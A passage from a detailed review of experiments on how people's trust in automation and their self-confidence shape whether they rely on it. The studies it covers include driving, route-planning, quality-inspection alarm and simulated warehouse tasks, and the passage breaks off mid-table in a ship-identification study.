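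The model predicted choices better than the difference between trust and self-confidence ratings did. Williams and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen round with the assistant on than to a randomly chosen round with it off. The area was 0.72 for the model and 0.58 for the difference in ratings, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

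The simple difference did poorly, but the comparison was uneven. The model has 152 fitted parameters and uses people's earlier choices to infer their current state. The difference included neither earlier choices nor personal bias, both of which are in Lee and Moray's equation. The self-confidence ratings may also have been too general. Williams and colleagues defined self-confidence for the players as confidence in "one's powers and abilities", which is broader than confidence in steering a penguin.

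Players also differed in how they explained their results. When players with low trust and low self-confidence got worse on both speed and collisions, their trust nearly always became high while their self-confidence stayed low, as though they blamed themselves. The same change followed when they improved with the assistant on its slowest settings, as though they credited the assistant. If people do reason this way, evidence alone will not correct low self-confidence, because neither success nor failure raises it.

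However, the estimates behind this account are erratic. After an improvement, the chance that these players moved to high trust was 99.8% on the slowest settings, 2% on the middle ones and 55% on the fastest. That pattern has no obvious psychological explanation, and 3,400 rounds of play is little data for estimating 152 parameters.

A simpler analysis of the ratings more firmly supports a link between trust and self-confidence. Among players with similar results, those who rated their self-confidence 10 points higher rated their trust about 3 points higher. Subtracting one rating from the other removes some of what they share, so the difference cannot distinguish a player who is high on both from one who is low on both.

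Williams and colleagues wanted to use the model in automation that estimates a person's trust and self-confidence and adjusts its feedback accordingly. Such a system might show a player that she herself had caused an improvement. They left the design of these systems to later work.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, built a system that teaches people to land a simulated drone. It tracks the learner's self-confidence, workload and skill, but not trust, and turns automated help on or off before most attempts. For a beginner with high self-confidence, its scoring favours leaving the help off, so that the learner finds out how they do without it. Because the system makes the choice, getting this evidence doesn't depend on the learner choosing to work without help.

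The results from 40 learners were mixed. For nine of them, the tutor prioritized correcting self-confidence throughout. These nine ended with an average score of 793 out of 1,000 when flying alone, enough for a safe landing, but rated their confidence at only 47 out of 100. The study had no comparison group with a fixed tutor, so it cannot show whether the personal adjustments helped anyone.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, kept a threshold but replaced self-confidence with perceived risk and workload. In their model, a driver uses the automation when trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or when perceived risk is below its threshold. They fitted the model separately to 16 people in a driving simulator. For 13 of them, its predictions of whether the automation was on or off were correct more than 80%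 of the time. For three of those 13, the model predicted no switches at all and scored well because they rarely or never switched. Jeevanandam and Jain then took seven drivers the model had fitted well, refitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them and fell to between 36% and 67% for the other three.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests Gao and Lee's ideas more closely. In the experiment, 240 people were asked to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After each trial, participants estimated the chance that the AI would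 get the next one right and rated their confidence in doing the task themselves.

Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, on average, about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. For example, someone who believes the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen five of its answers, should lower that estimate by 10 points after one mistake. People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When two people's beliefs differed by 10 points at the end of one task, they differed by about 3 points at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another.

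Belief in the AI and self-confidence both predicted who let the AI answer. With the other held constant, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI increased the odds by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14%. Subtracting one rating from the other assumes that the two effects are equal and opposite, which could be true here given the margins of error. Unlike Williams and colleagues, Biswas and colleagues asked about confidence in the particular task, which may partly explain why their self-confidence result fits the claim better.

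Participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one after every trial, so they could learn how good the AI was even on trials they answered themselves. But when they let the AI answer, they gave no answer of their own and learned less about how well they would have done.

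## Tests with pilots, drivers and route planners

By 2006, when Gao and Lee asked for tests of their model on other tasks, researchers had already tested the simpler idea behind it outside the simulated plant. Victor Riley studied students and airline pilots, a team in Seattle studied drivers, and a Dutch group let people plan a route themselves or leave it to a computer. The drivers are an especially useful comparison because, unlike the plant's operators, who were beginners, they have years of evidence about how well they get around their own city.

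### Riley's diagram

Riley began publishing on the question in 1989, before Lee and Moray's first experiment came out. As Prinzel (2002) explains in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA report, Riley expected people's use of automation to depend on self-confidence, workload, skill and other factors as well as trust. He drew these factors in a diagram with arrows leading to reliance, by which he meant the probability that an operator will use the automation.

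In the diagram, the more accurate the machine is, the more the operator trusts it and the more likely she is to use it. It also shows that her skill affects how accurately she works by hand, which affects her self-confidence. High self-confidence makes her less likely to use the automation. Workload and perceived risk also affect the choice.

Workload could affect reliance even when neither trust nor self-confidence seems to change. Suppose a pilot trusts the autopilot slightly less than she trusts her own flying. On a quiet stretch she flies by hand, as the claim predicts. On a busy approach she also has to talk to air traffic control and reprogram the route, so she turns the autopilot on. Her general opinion of her flying may not have changed, but she might be much less confident of flying well by hand while doing everything else. Some of the effect of workload may therefore be an effect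 of self-confidence that a general question does not measure.

The diagram lists factors that might matter but, unlike Lee and Moray's equation, gives them no weights. It therefore can't be used to predict what an operator will do when, say, high workload favours automation and high self-confidence favours manual control. It has so many arrows that almost any result could fit it.

### Students and airline pilots

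Riley tested parts of the diagram with a simple computer game. People sorted characters on a screen while doing a second task. They could sort by hand or let automation do it, and the automation sometimes failed.

Self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation, as the claim predicts, but it was not related to their skill. This contradicts the idea that skill affects self-confidence through accuracy. People can therefore behave just as the claim predicts and still misuse or neglect the automation, because they misjudge their own skill.

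Riley also gave the task to airline pilots. They relied on automation more than the students did, and many left it on after it had begun to fail, whereas students tended to turn it off. This would be a difference in bias in Lee and Moray's equation. It fits poorly with the weights Raeth and Reising later proposed for pilots, in which an experienced pilot's general attitude to automation had very little influence. Airline pilots use automation every day, often under procedures that specify when to use it, and may bring that habit to a computer game. They also differ from students in age, training and selection by employers, so the comparison cannot show that flying experience caused the difference.

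A person who leaves failing automation on may not have noticed the failure. Prinzel describes an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system at the same time. The automation either corrected a constant share of faults (56.25% or 87.5%) or alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant, even at the lower rate, and the problem appeared within 20 minutes. Someone who misses a failure has no new reason to trust the automation less, so their continued use of it is weak evidence of how they weigh trust against self-confidence.

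In his own experiment, Prinzel used similar tasks to study people's confidence in their ability to monitor a system. High confidence made people less likely to become complacent about the automation, but it also limited how they used automation to manage their workload. A confident operator may therefore monitor a machine better but be slower to hand work over to it when overloaded. Prinzel cites earlier research in which people who were more confident in their ability to do a task persisted at it longer. This might help explain why some of Lee and Moray's operators kept controlling the plant by hand until it failed.

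### Traffic reports in Seattle and New City

Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz tested how drivers respond to traffic information that is sometimes wrong. They published the study as a journal article in 1997 and in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). The 48 drivers were aged 18 to 35 and knew Seattle well, having lived there for almost 11 years on average. One screen showed video of the road ahead, and another showed a map on which the drivers chose their route.

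Each driver made two trips across Seattle and two across "New City", an invented city with Seattle's road network rotated 90 degrees. Each trip covered seven stretches of road. Before driving each one, drivers had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. They could also ask about any other stretch, as often as they liked and at no cost. All the reports were correct on the first two trips. On the last two, reports were 71% accurate for half of the drivers (two false reports in seven) and 43% accurate for the other half (four false reports in seven).

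Drivers started each trip with a possible bonus of $15. They lost between 5 cents and $2.14 for each stretch that was not on the best route, and half of the remaining bonus for each stretch with heavy traffic, so a first traffic jam could cost $7.50 and a second another $3.75. After every stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

Trust fell after false reports and partly recovered after correct ones. It was lower when the system was 43% accurate than when it was 71% accurate. Drivers apparently judged the system more on whether it was right than on how much its mistakes harmed them. Average trust was 68.8 when the system had missed a traffic jam and 71.3 when it had warned of one that did not exist, a difference that was not statistically significant.

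Trust did not differ between the two cities, but drivers' self-confidence and results did:

| Measure | Seattle | New City |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence, all trips | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| Money lost when reports were correct | $10.34 | $8.67 |
| Requests for traffic information per trip | 32.3 | 29.8 |

When the traffic information was completely accurate, drivers lost $1.67 more per trip in a city they knew than in one they didn't. They asked for traffic reports at least as often in the familiar city, so a failure to check doesn't explain the difference. Kantowitz and colleagues suggested that people in a familiar place rely on their own mental picture of the traffic, and either discount the system's information or average the two. Someone who has sat in jams on a bridge for years may avoid it even when the system correctly shows that it is clear.

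This is better evidence for the role of self-confidence than most of the plant experiments provide, because trust was about the same in both cities and so would not explain the extra losses in Seattle. Trust minus self-confidence was lower there, as the claim requires. However, self-confidence differed by only 4.9 points out of 100 between the cities, and knowing a city also changes other things, such as which roads people enjoy driving on.

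Average trust fell below average self-confidence for drivers who received 43% accurate reports. When Kantowitz and colleagues separated the two cities, trust was lower than self-confidence only in Seattle. The Seattle drivers had good reason to prefer their own judgement, since a report of "light" or "heavy" that is right 43% of the time is less accurate than a coin toss. In New City, drivers still trusted the same reports at least as much as themselves. Knowing the roads made drivers too critical of a fully accurate system, but it may also have protected them from trusting an inaccurate one too much.

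Kantowitz and colleagues concluded that drivers will accept a system that is 71% accurate but ignore a very inaccurate one, especially in a place they know. They recommended that designers aim for more than 71%, and expected such systems to sell more easily for rental cars than to people driving in their home city. But the evidence that drivers accepted or ignored the reports is indirect. Drivers lost more money when reports were false, but they would have done so even if they had believed every report. This problem affects the comparisons between accurate and inaccurate reports, but not the comparison between cities with correct reports.

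Some other results even suggest that drivers kept using poor information. They asked for it more often when it was inaccurate, 34.8 times per trip compared with 27.3. Before each trip, they had drawn the route they would normally take or thought they might take. The overlap between the planned and actual routes fell from 64.6% with accurate reports to 47.5% with inaccurate ones, whereas it should have risen if drivers had stopped trusting the system and returned to their own plans. False warnings of heavy traffic could produce this pattern among drivers who still took them seriously.

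Kantowitz and colleagues did not report whether the individual drivers who ignored the system had lower scores for trust minus self-confidence. They also found that this difference was less consistent than either rating alone. For example, it diverged between the two groups of drivers on the second trip, before either group had received a false report. Patton later warned that subtracting one rating from another combines the errors of both, and that warning applies here.

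Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of knowing the roads. Bonsall and Parry found that people accepted less advice as they got to know an invented road network, while Allen and colleagues found no effect of knowing a real one in California. Kantowitz and colleagues used matched cities to separate knowing the roads from getting used to the device. Practice with the device seemed to help, as average losses fell from $9.80 on the first trip to $9.20 on the second, but knowing the city increased losses.

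### Choosing between a map and a route planner

The Seattle drivers always chose the route themselves. In *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence, and the allocation of control* (2003), De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis let participants either plan a route by hand or leave it to an automatic planner. The experimenters varied the error rate in each mode separately, testing all four combinations of high and low error rates.

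The experimenters fixed the mode on some trials and let participants choose on others. The fixed trials gave everyone recent experience of both modes. This avoided a problem that Gao and Lee later modelled, in which people don't see how well the mode they aren't using would perform.

A high error rate in the planner lowered trust in it, and a high error rate in manual planning lowered self-confidence by a smaller amount. The difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted how often people used the planner when they could choose. This is some of the clearest evidence for the claim outside process control, because it links each person's ratings to a free choice.

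De Vries and colleagues also used mediation tests to check whether the planner's errors affected people's choices by changing their trust. Suppose, for example, that people who see many planner errors choose the planner 20 percentage points less often than people who see few. If the gap shrinks to 5 points among people with equal trust, most of the effect seems to pass through trust. The study's results supported this explanation, but they cannot fully establish it because the experimenters controlled the errors and only measured trust. Something else that errors produce, such as annoyance, might lower both trust and use.

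People who did worse by hand were not more likely to choose the planner, even though their self-confidence had fallen somewhat. Participants generally leaned towards manual control, so a small fall in self-confidence may not have been enough to change their choice. The result is therefore compatible with the looser reading of the claim, but people's own mistakes may do little to make them use the automation.

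Lee and Moray saw the same asymmetry in 1992, but the plant's faults may have caused part of it. In route planning, both modes remained available and both made errors, so the asymmetry there more likely arose because people count a machine's mistakes more heavily than their own. They know why they took a wrong turn and can resolve to be more careful, but they seldom know why an automated planner chose a bad route.

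In some studies, people lean towards automation, as Riley's pilots did, so a preference for manual control is not universal. Which way people lean may depend on whether they enjoy the task, whether they are used to automation from their job, or which mode they start in.

Outside experiments, people often form an opinion of a route planner before using it. In *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation* (2008), De Vries and Midden point out that most experiments on trust in systems overlook this, and they studied how other people's evaluations of a planner affect trust. A glowing review can raise someone's trust in a planner before their first trip but contains no information about their own map-reading ability, so their trust may change a good deal while their self-confidence stays the same.

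### Comparing accuracy instead of attitudes

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), working with the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a slightly different comparison in *A Framework of Automation Use*. In their account, people estimate how reliable the aid is and how reliable they are without it. The gap between these estimates is the aid's perceived utility. If someone thinks she gets 80% of cases right and the aid gets 90% right, its perceived utility is 10 percentage points, and she has a reason to follow it. If she thinks she gets 95% right, the same aid seems 5 points worse than working alone.

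The two estimates are in the same units, which avoids one problem with subtracting self-confidence from trust. A difference of zero means that the person thinks she and the aid are equally accurate. But trust is broader than an estimate of accuracy. An operator can believe that a controller has been right 95% of the time and still not trust it on a day when the plant is behaving strangely. A question about trust might detect her doubt, which a comparison of past accuracy would miss.

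Lee and Moray treated trust and self-confidence as separate inputs to a decision, whereas in Dzindolet's framework, a person's opinion of her own ability affects the aid's perceived utility, which influences her trust. If she comes to think more highly of her own work, the aid looks less useful and her trust in it falls, even though she thinks it is as accurate as before. Subtracting self-confidence from that trust rating would count the change in her self-confidence twice. Among Williams and colleagues' players, however, those with higher self-confidence also tended to report higher trust. That doesn't rule out people comparing the aid with themselves, because some may give high ratings to everything.

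Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments on perceived utility with nearly 275 students, who did a visual detection task with help from an automated aid or another person. Participants tended to rely on themselves, as the route planners had. They rated automated aids above human ones, but in practice they were more likely to reject the automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, which makes it attractive in a questionnaire but makes each error more noticeable during the task.

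That explanation led to three further studies, reported in Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues' *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid to help them. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased both their trust and their reliance, including when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it.

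These results are hard to explain if people simply keep a fair count of the aid's successes and their own. Giving people a reason for an error doesn't change how many errors the aid has made, but it might persuade them that the error was a special case, or make the machine's mistakes seem as understandable as their own. Either way, the comparison between the aid and oneself depends heavily on how people interpret errors. This would also help explain why, in de Vries and colleagues' experiment, the route planner's errors affected people's choices but their own errors in manual planning did not.

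People can also compare their options accurately and still choose the worse one. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes appraisal errors from action errors. An operator makes an appraisal error if she misjudges how useful the automatic or manual option is, and an action error if she knows which option would give the better result but picks the other. A driver who wrongly thinks he knows a faster way than the route planner makes an appraisal error. One who knows that the planner is faster but ignores it because he likes finding his own way makes an action error. Feedback about accuracy could help the first driver but probably not the second.

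More recent work suggests that better technology alone will not stop people from underusing aids. *Leaving money on the table*, a 2025 paper on diagnostic aids, tested 127 people on detecting signals with and without an aid. It examined whether people use an aid less efficiently when the aid is more reliable or their own task is harder, and found that they got a smaller share of the available benefit as aids became more useful. To use invented numbers, an aid that could raise accuracy from 70% to 80% might bring people to 78%, four-fifths of the possible gain, while one that could raise it to 95% might bring them to 85%, three-fifths of the possible gain. A person's reliance can therefore rise as an aid improves, as either comparison predicts, and still fall further behind what the aid's accuracy would justify.

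## Alarm systems and the effect of performance feedback

Operators usually cannot choose whether to have an alarm, as a driver can with a route planner, but they can decide how much attention to pay to it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether people in this situation compare their trust in the alarm with their self-confidence, and whether they use the alarm better when they learn after each decision if they were right.

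### A quality-control task

Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. They saw pictures of vertical bars whose length gave a clue to whether a product was good or faulty. The lengths for good and faulty products overlapped, so nobody could get every decision right. Half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and every point was a ticket in a small cash lottery.

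One second after each picture appeared, the alarm system showed either a red bar reading "Sort out" or a green one reading "Pass". Half of the students had an alarm that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. Each alarm gave as many false alarms as misses. Over the 200 decisions of the main test, we would expect the better alarm to miss about 10 faulty products and raise about 10 false alarms, and the worse one to make each error about 30 times.

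Wiczorek and Meyer scored both alarms and people with d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(share of faulty products rejected) − z(share of good products rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The better alarm had a d′ of 2.6 and the worse one 1.05. Students working alone averaged 1.79, which means about 81% correct for someone who makes both kinds of error equally often. The researchers had adjusted the bar lengths so that the students' d′ would fall between those of the two alarms. A student who had to rely entirely on either the alarm or their own judgment should therefore have obeyed the better alarm and ignored the worse one.

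Students first inspected 60 products by hand and rated their confidence in their decisions on a five-point scale. They then practised with their alarm for 80 trials and rated their trust in it on a similar scale. After the main test, they gave both ratings again. Half of the students saw "you were right" or "you were wrong" after each decision in the manual and main tests. Everyone had this feedback during practice, so even the group described as having no feedback had seen it on 140 trials.

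Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far students followed the alarm by comparing their decisions with and without it. For example, a student working alone might reject 80% of faulty products and 20% of good ones, but only 60% of faulty products and 7% of good ones when the cue is green. The green cue has made her more reluctant to reject any product, a shift of about 0.6 as measured in signal detection theory. A shift of zero would mean that the cue made no difference to her. The shift on green cues is reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, and the opposite shift on red cues is compliance.

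### What changed with feedback

These are the averages from the main test:

| Measure | Better alarm, feedback | Better alarm, no feedback | Worse alarm, feedback | Worse alarm, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Shift on red cues | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift on green cues | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| d′ with the alarm | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

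Students who received feedback followed the alarms more and were more confident, but their trust was no higher. Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that feedback increased trust, but their analysis found no such effect. They had expected feedback to work by raising trust or lowering overconfidence, and it did neither. Perhaps students learned from the feedback what tended to happen when they overruled a cue, and changed their behavior without changing their general opinion of the alarm.

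Feedback improved performance only with the better alarm, where d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.5, or from roughly 84% to 89% correct. Even with feedback, these students would have done slightly better by obeying every cue. Students with the worse alarm did not learn from feedback to ignore the alarm.

### Following an alarm they trusted less than themselves

Before the main test, students with the worse alarm rated their trust in it at 2.53 on average, while average confidence in working by hand was 3.48. Both red and green cues still influenced these students' decisions, although they would have ignored the alarm if people simply chose whichever they rated higher. Their d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.6, or from roughly 81% to 79% correct.

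The ratings predicted individual behavior little better. Trust after practice correlated at 0.31 with following green cues but did not correlate significantly with following red ones. Confidence in working by hand was not significantly correlated with either. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that their results did not support the idea that people compare trust with self-confidence.

The experiment is good evidence against the literal reading of the claim, but weaker evidence against the looser one. Students followed the better alarm more, and their trust in it was higher relative to their self-confidence. However, trust alone would predict the same result, because there was no reason to expect confidence in doing the task by hand to differ between groups that had not yet seen their alarm. The lack of a correlation with self-confidence is not decisive either, because it rests on one five-point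 question and a study of 80 people could easily miss a true correlation of −0.2. The correlation with trust combines both alarms, so it may partly reflect that students both trusted and followed the better alarm more.

A pump operator has to choose automatic or manual control even when her trust in the automation and her self-confidence are nearly equal, but an alarm that is always present allows a compromise. An inspector can reject plainly faulty products, pass plainly good ones, and follow the alarm in doubtful cases. She can also adjust how much the alarm influences her according to how much she trusts it.

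Shifting the cut-off towards the alarm's recommendation can be sensible even with the worse alarm. If the alarm's mistakes are unrelated to hers, a student who is right 81% of the time alone could reach about 84% with a shift of about 0.5. The average shifts with the worse alarm were not far from this, between 0.2 and 0.6, yet students did worse than they had alone. They may have followed the alarm inconsistently or looked less carefully at the pictures once they had it. The alarm may also have tended to be wrong about the same products as they were.

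People might still compare trust with self-confidence, but separately for each product. A student who is generally more confident in herself than in the alarm may have very little confidence in her judgment of one borderline bar and follow the alarm for that bar. A single rating for a whole block of trials cannot show whether she does this.

Wiczorek and Meyer prefer the explanation that people treat the alarm as a teammate. They cite Harvey and Fischer's 1997 study of advice between people, in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices never accepted more than about 40% of the advice they were offered. People may feel that they ought to use even a poor assistant, and that they ought to contribute something themselves even when the assistant is good. This would explain why they overused the worse alarm and underused the better one. The experiment did not test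 this explanation, but another could by telling some operators exactly which decisions are theirs. Wiczorek and Meyer also suggest alarms that show how certain each warning is, so that people can follow the strong warnings and check the weak ones themselves.

The research Patton reviewed fits this contrast between alarms and switches. When automation is always present, trust, accuracy, task difficulty and experience all affect how much people depend on it. When people control whether it is present, a small body of research suggests that their decision depends on trust and self-confidence together, and that accuracy and difficulty have no effect.

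### An aid that gets better or worse

The accuracy of Wiczorek and Meyer's alarms stayed constant. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied aids whose accuracy changed. In 300 trials, participants judged which of two colours was more common in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid's accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

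Trust started high in the group whose aid became less reliable, then fell. It also fell in the group whose aid improved. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to regain after people have used a very unreliable system, and suggested that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

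The aid's reliability had a greater influence on trust when participants were more confident in their own colour judgements. This makes sense if people check the recommendation against their own answer. Someone who is sure that an image is mostly blue will count "orange" as a mistake, while someone who is unsure may assume that the aid is right. Self-confidence would then affect how quickly trust falls when the aid gets worse, as well as setting the level that trust has to exceed for someone to rely on the aid. The difference between trust and self-confidence could therefore change sharply for a confident person and hardly at all for an unconfident one.

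People's accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both groups of the first experiment, which suggests that they kept using the improving aid even as they reported trusting it less. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured reliance directly. Its 80 participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Reliance was the proportion of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials as the aid improved, and fell by about 3 points per block as the aid declined. Neither trend was statistically clear alone, but the difference between the two trends was. Average trust and self-confidence did not change significantly in either group, so trust relative to self-confidence cannot explain why reliance changed.

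Participants received no feedback, so it is puzzling that their reliance changed. A possible explanation is that their disagreements with the aid changed. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. She is wrong in every disagreement with an aid that is always right, but right in 70% of her disagreements with an aid that only guesses. If she tends to feel surer when she is right, she will switch to the aid's answer less often when the aid is poor, even if she trusts both aids equally. This tendency need not be strong, and Holland and colleagues found that switching still made people's answers worse when the aid was unreliable.

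### Feedback while reliability changes

Holland and colleagues suspected that feedback would help people judge their own ability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran a similar colour task in which 80 people learned the correct answer after every trial. The aid again improved from 50% to 100% or declined from 100% to 50%, and participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

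Neither trust nor self-confidence ratings changed significantly from block to block, even with 300 rounds of feedback. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, including when it was no better than guessing. The other group's trust did not grow as its aid became perfect. Self-confidence was similar in both groups. Accuracy still followed the aid's reliability, particularly in the group whose aid declined.

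Holland and Neyedli suggested that feedback had stabilised trust and that this could make people complacent. But they had no comparison group without feedback, and trust had been just as stable in the 2024 experiment, where nobody received any. The accuracy results are also hard to interpret, because participants in the 2025 study did not answer before seeing the recommendation. Accuracy can change with the aid's reliability even when reliance stays the same. For example, someone who follows the aid on half of the trials and gets 70% of the others right unaided will score 85% with a perfect aid and 60% with one that guesses.

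The kind of feedback may also matter. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) had 20 people identify targets with automated help. Ten received feedback on the automation's performance and ten on their own. Feedback on the automation better helped people revise their estimates of its reliability in time, especially after large, long-lasting changes. Trust ratings and performance did not differ between the groups, although a study of this size could detect only large effects. People may therefore notice that a system has become less accurate without reporting less trust in it, which is a problem for predictions that rely on trust ratings.

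### Confidence in doing and confidence in supervising

Another difficulty is that "self-confidence" can refer to different abilities. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation*, a 2025 conference paper, concerns how drivers' moment-to-moment trust in vehicle automation relates to their confidence in monitoring it. Lee and Moray asked about confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A driver who has steered safely for 20 years may be confident that she can keep a car in its lane, yet doubt that, after watching the automation work perfectly for half an hour, she would notice it drifting.

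Confidence in steering should make drivers rely on the automation less, but confidence in monitoring should make them rely on it more, because drivers who expect to catch its mistakes have less to fear from them. Suppose two drivers both rate their trust at 6 and their confidence in steering at 7, but one rates her confidence in monitoring at 9 and the other rates his at 3. Subtracting confidence in steering from trust gives −1 for both. Subtracting confidence in monitoring instead gives −3 for her and +3 for him, which would predict that he uses the automation more, although she has the better reason to use it.

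In the colour task, answering and spotting a wrong recommendation require nearly the same ability, because both depend on seeing which colour is more common. This may be why people's confidence in the task was related to how closely their trust followed the aid's reliability. In driving, monitoring the automation also requires sustained attention and the ability to take over quickly. Practice at steering may improve either very little, and drivers see few failures to learn from when the automation is reliable.

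Some questionnaires leave unclear which ability people are rating. Wiczorek and Meyer's students were most confident after using the better alarm with feedback, but they were rating their decisions in the previous block, which the alarm had helped them make. A rating of 4.0 could describe their own skill, the alarm's accuracy or how well they had used it. The researchers recommended that future studies separate the person's contribution from the system's. For drivers, that would mean asking separately how well they could steer without the automation and how reliably they would notice and correct its mistakes.

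## Larger tests with automation people could switch on or off

Wiczorek and Meyer's students could not switch off their alarm, and their confidence ratings may have partly reflected its help. Patton avoided both problems in three experiments by letting people switch the automation on or off and asking how confident they were of doing the task without it. She recruited 296 people in all, many times more than the plant experiments had. The full results are in her dissertation. Her publication list from June 2024 includes a short conference paper on self-confidence, trust and workload, but no journal article on the three experiments.

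### A prompt in a warehouse

In Patton's first experiment, 155 students did two jobs at once in a simulated warehouse. On one side of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and students had three seconds to click "Dispatch" once it was full. On the other side, they matched a four-letter barcode to one of four options. The automation helped only with the truck. It showed "DISPATCH" in large red letters when the truck was full, but students still had to click. In every 15 trucks it missed one and gave one false alarm, which made it about 86% reliable.

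Patton varied the difficulty of the barcode task by using letter strings that were easy to tell apart, such as XTKL and COPQ, or easy to confuse, such as OQCU and OQPC. Students worked both with and without the prompt at one level of difficulty, then chose whether to have it for the next block. They repeated this at the other level, so each student made two choices.

Her main comparisons cover 143 students. Harder barcodes lowered their matching accuracy from 93% to 81%, and the share of trucks they dispatched on time from 63% to 57%. But 60% chose the prompt when the barcodes were hard and 55% when they were easy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −5 to +15 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

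Patton's explanation is that the students did not feel any less capable. In her table, average self-confidence was 6.55 out of 10 with hard barcodes and 6.33 with easy ones. Her text reverses the two figures, but the difference was not significant either way. Students rated their confidence in dispatching trucks, which the barcodes affected only by taking up attention. They may not have noticed that they were missing more trucks, and so had no new reason to want help.

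Students who never chose the prompt trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the prompt, lower among those who chose it once, and lowest among those who chose it twice. Students who never chose it also had the largest excess of self-confidence over trust. Patton's test statistics imply that differences between these three groups account for about 6% of the variation in students' ranks on trust, 10% on self-confidence and 14% on the difference between the two, so in this experiment the difference was more closely related to use of the prompt than either rating alone.

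The difference between trust and self-confidence did not work as a threshold at zero. The average student's self-confidence was about one point higher than their trust, but more than half of the choices favoured the prompt. Accepting a prompt commits a student to very little, since they can ignore it and dispatch the truck whenever they like. Lee and Moray's operators, by contrast, had to hand over control of a pump. People may be willing to accept help from automation they trust less than themselves if they can easily ignore it.

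### Working by hand first

Half of the students tried the task by hand before they tried it with the prompt, and the other half did the reverse. The group that started by hand chose the prompt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the other group. Patton had expected the opposite, because students who started with the prompt would be used to it.

Trust and self-confidence do not explain this result, because the two groups' average ratings were almost identical. By contrast, de Vries and colleagues had found a lower trust-confidence difference in people who used their route planner first. Patton suggests that students who had struggled by hand noticed more clearly how much the prompt helped.

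A simpler possibility is inertia, like the effect of previous use in Lee and Moray's equation. Students who started by hand had the prompt on in the block just before they chose, while those who started with the prompt had just been working without it. If some students in both groups kept doing what they had just been doing, those who started by hand would use the prompt more. An extra block before the choice, with the prompt on for everyone or off for everyone, would separate the two explanations.

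The two explanations for this result have different implications for training. Patton proposes that practising difficult work by hand first may encourage operators to use automation later. This should help if practice teaches people how useful the automation is. But if the result was due to inertia, the benefit might disappear as soon as someone started a shift with the automation off.

### Finding the hostile ship

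In the second experiment, difficulty affected the same task that the automation helped with. Fifty-one people took part online, and Patton analysed results from 50. Participants steered a ship around a screen with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship, moving closer at each move, or shadowed it by copying its movements. The others patrolled or headed for the place where the participant had started. Participants moved between 6 and 35 times, then identified the hostile ship and said whether it was hunting or shadowing.

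A machine-learning aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow when its confidence was at least 50% and in red when it was at least 75%. After four blocks without the aid and four with it, participants could switch it on in each of eight trials. The aid was off by default, and participants could change this setting until their sixth move.

| Ships | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with aid | Chose the aid |
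|---|---|---|---|
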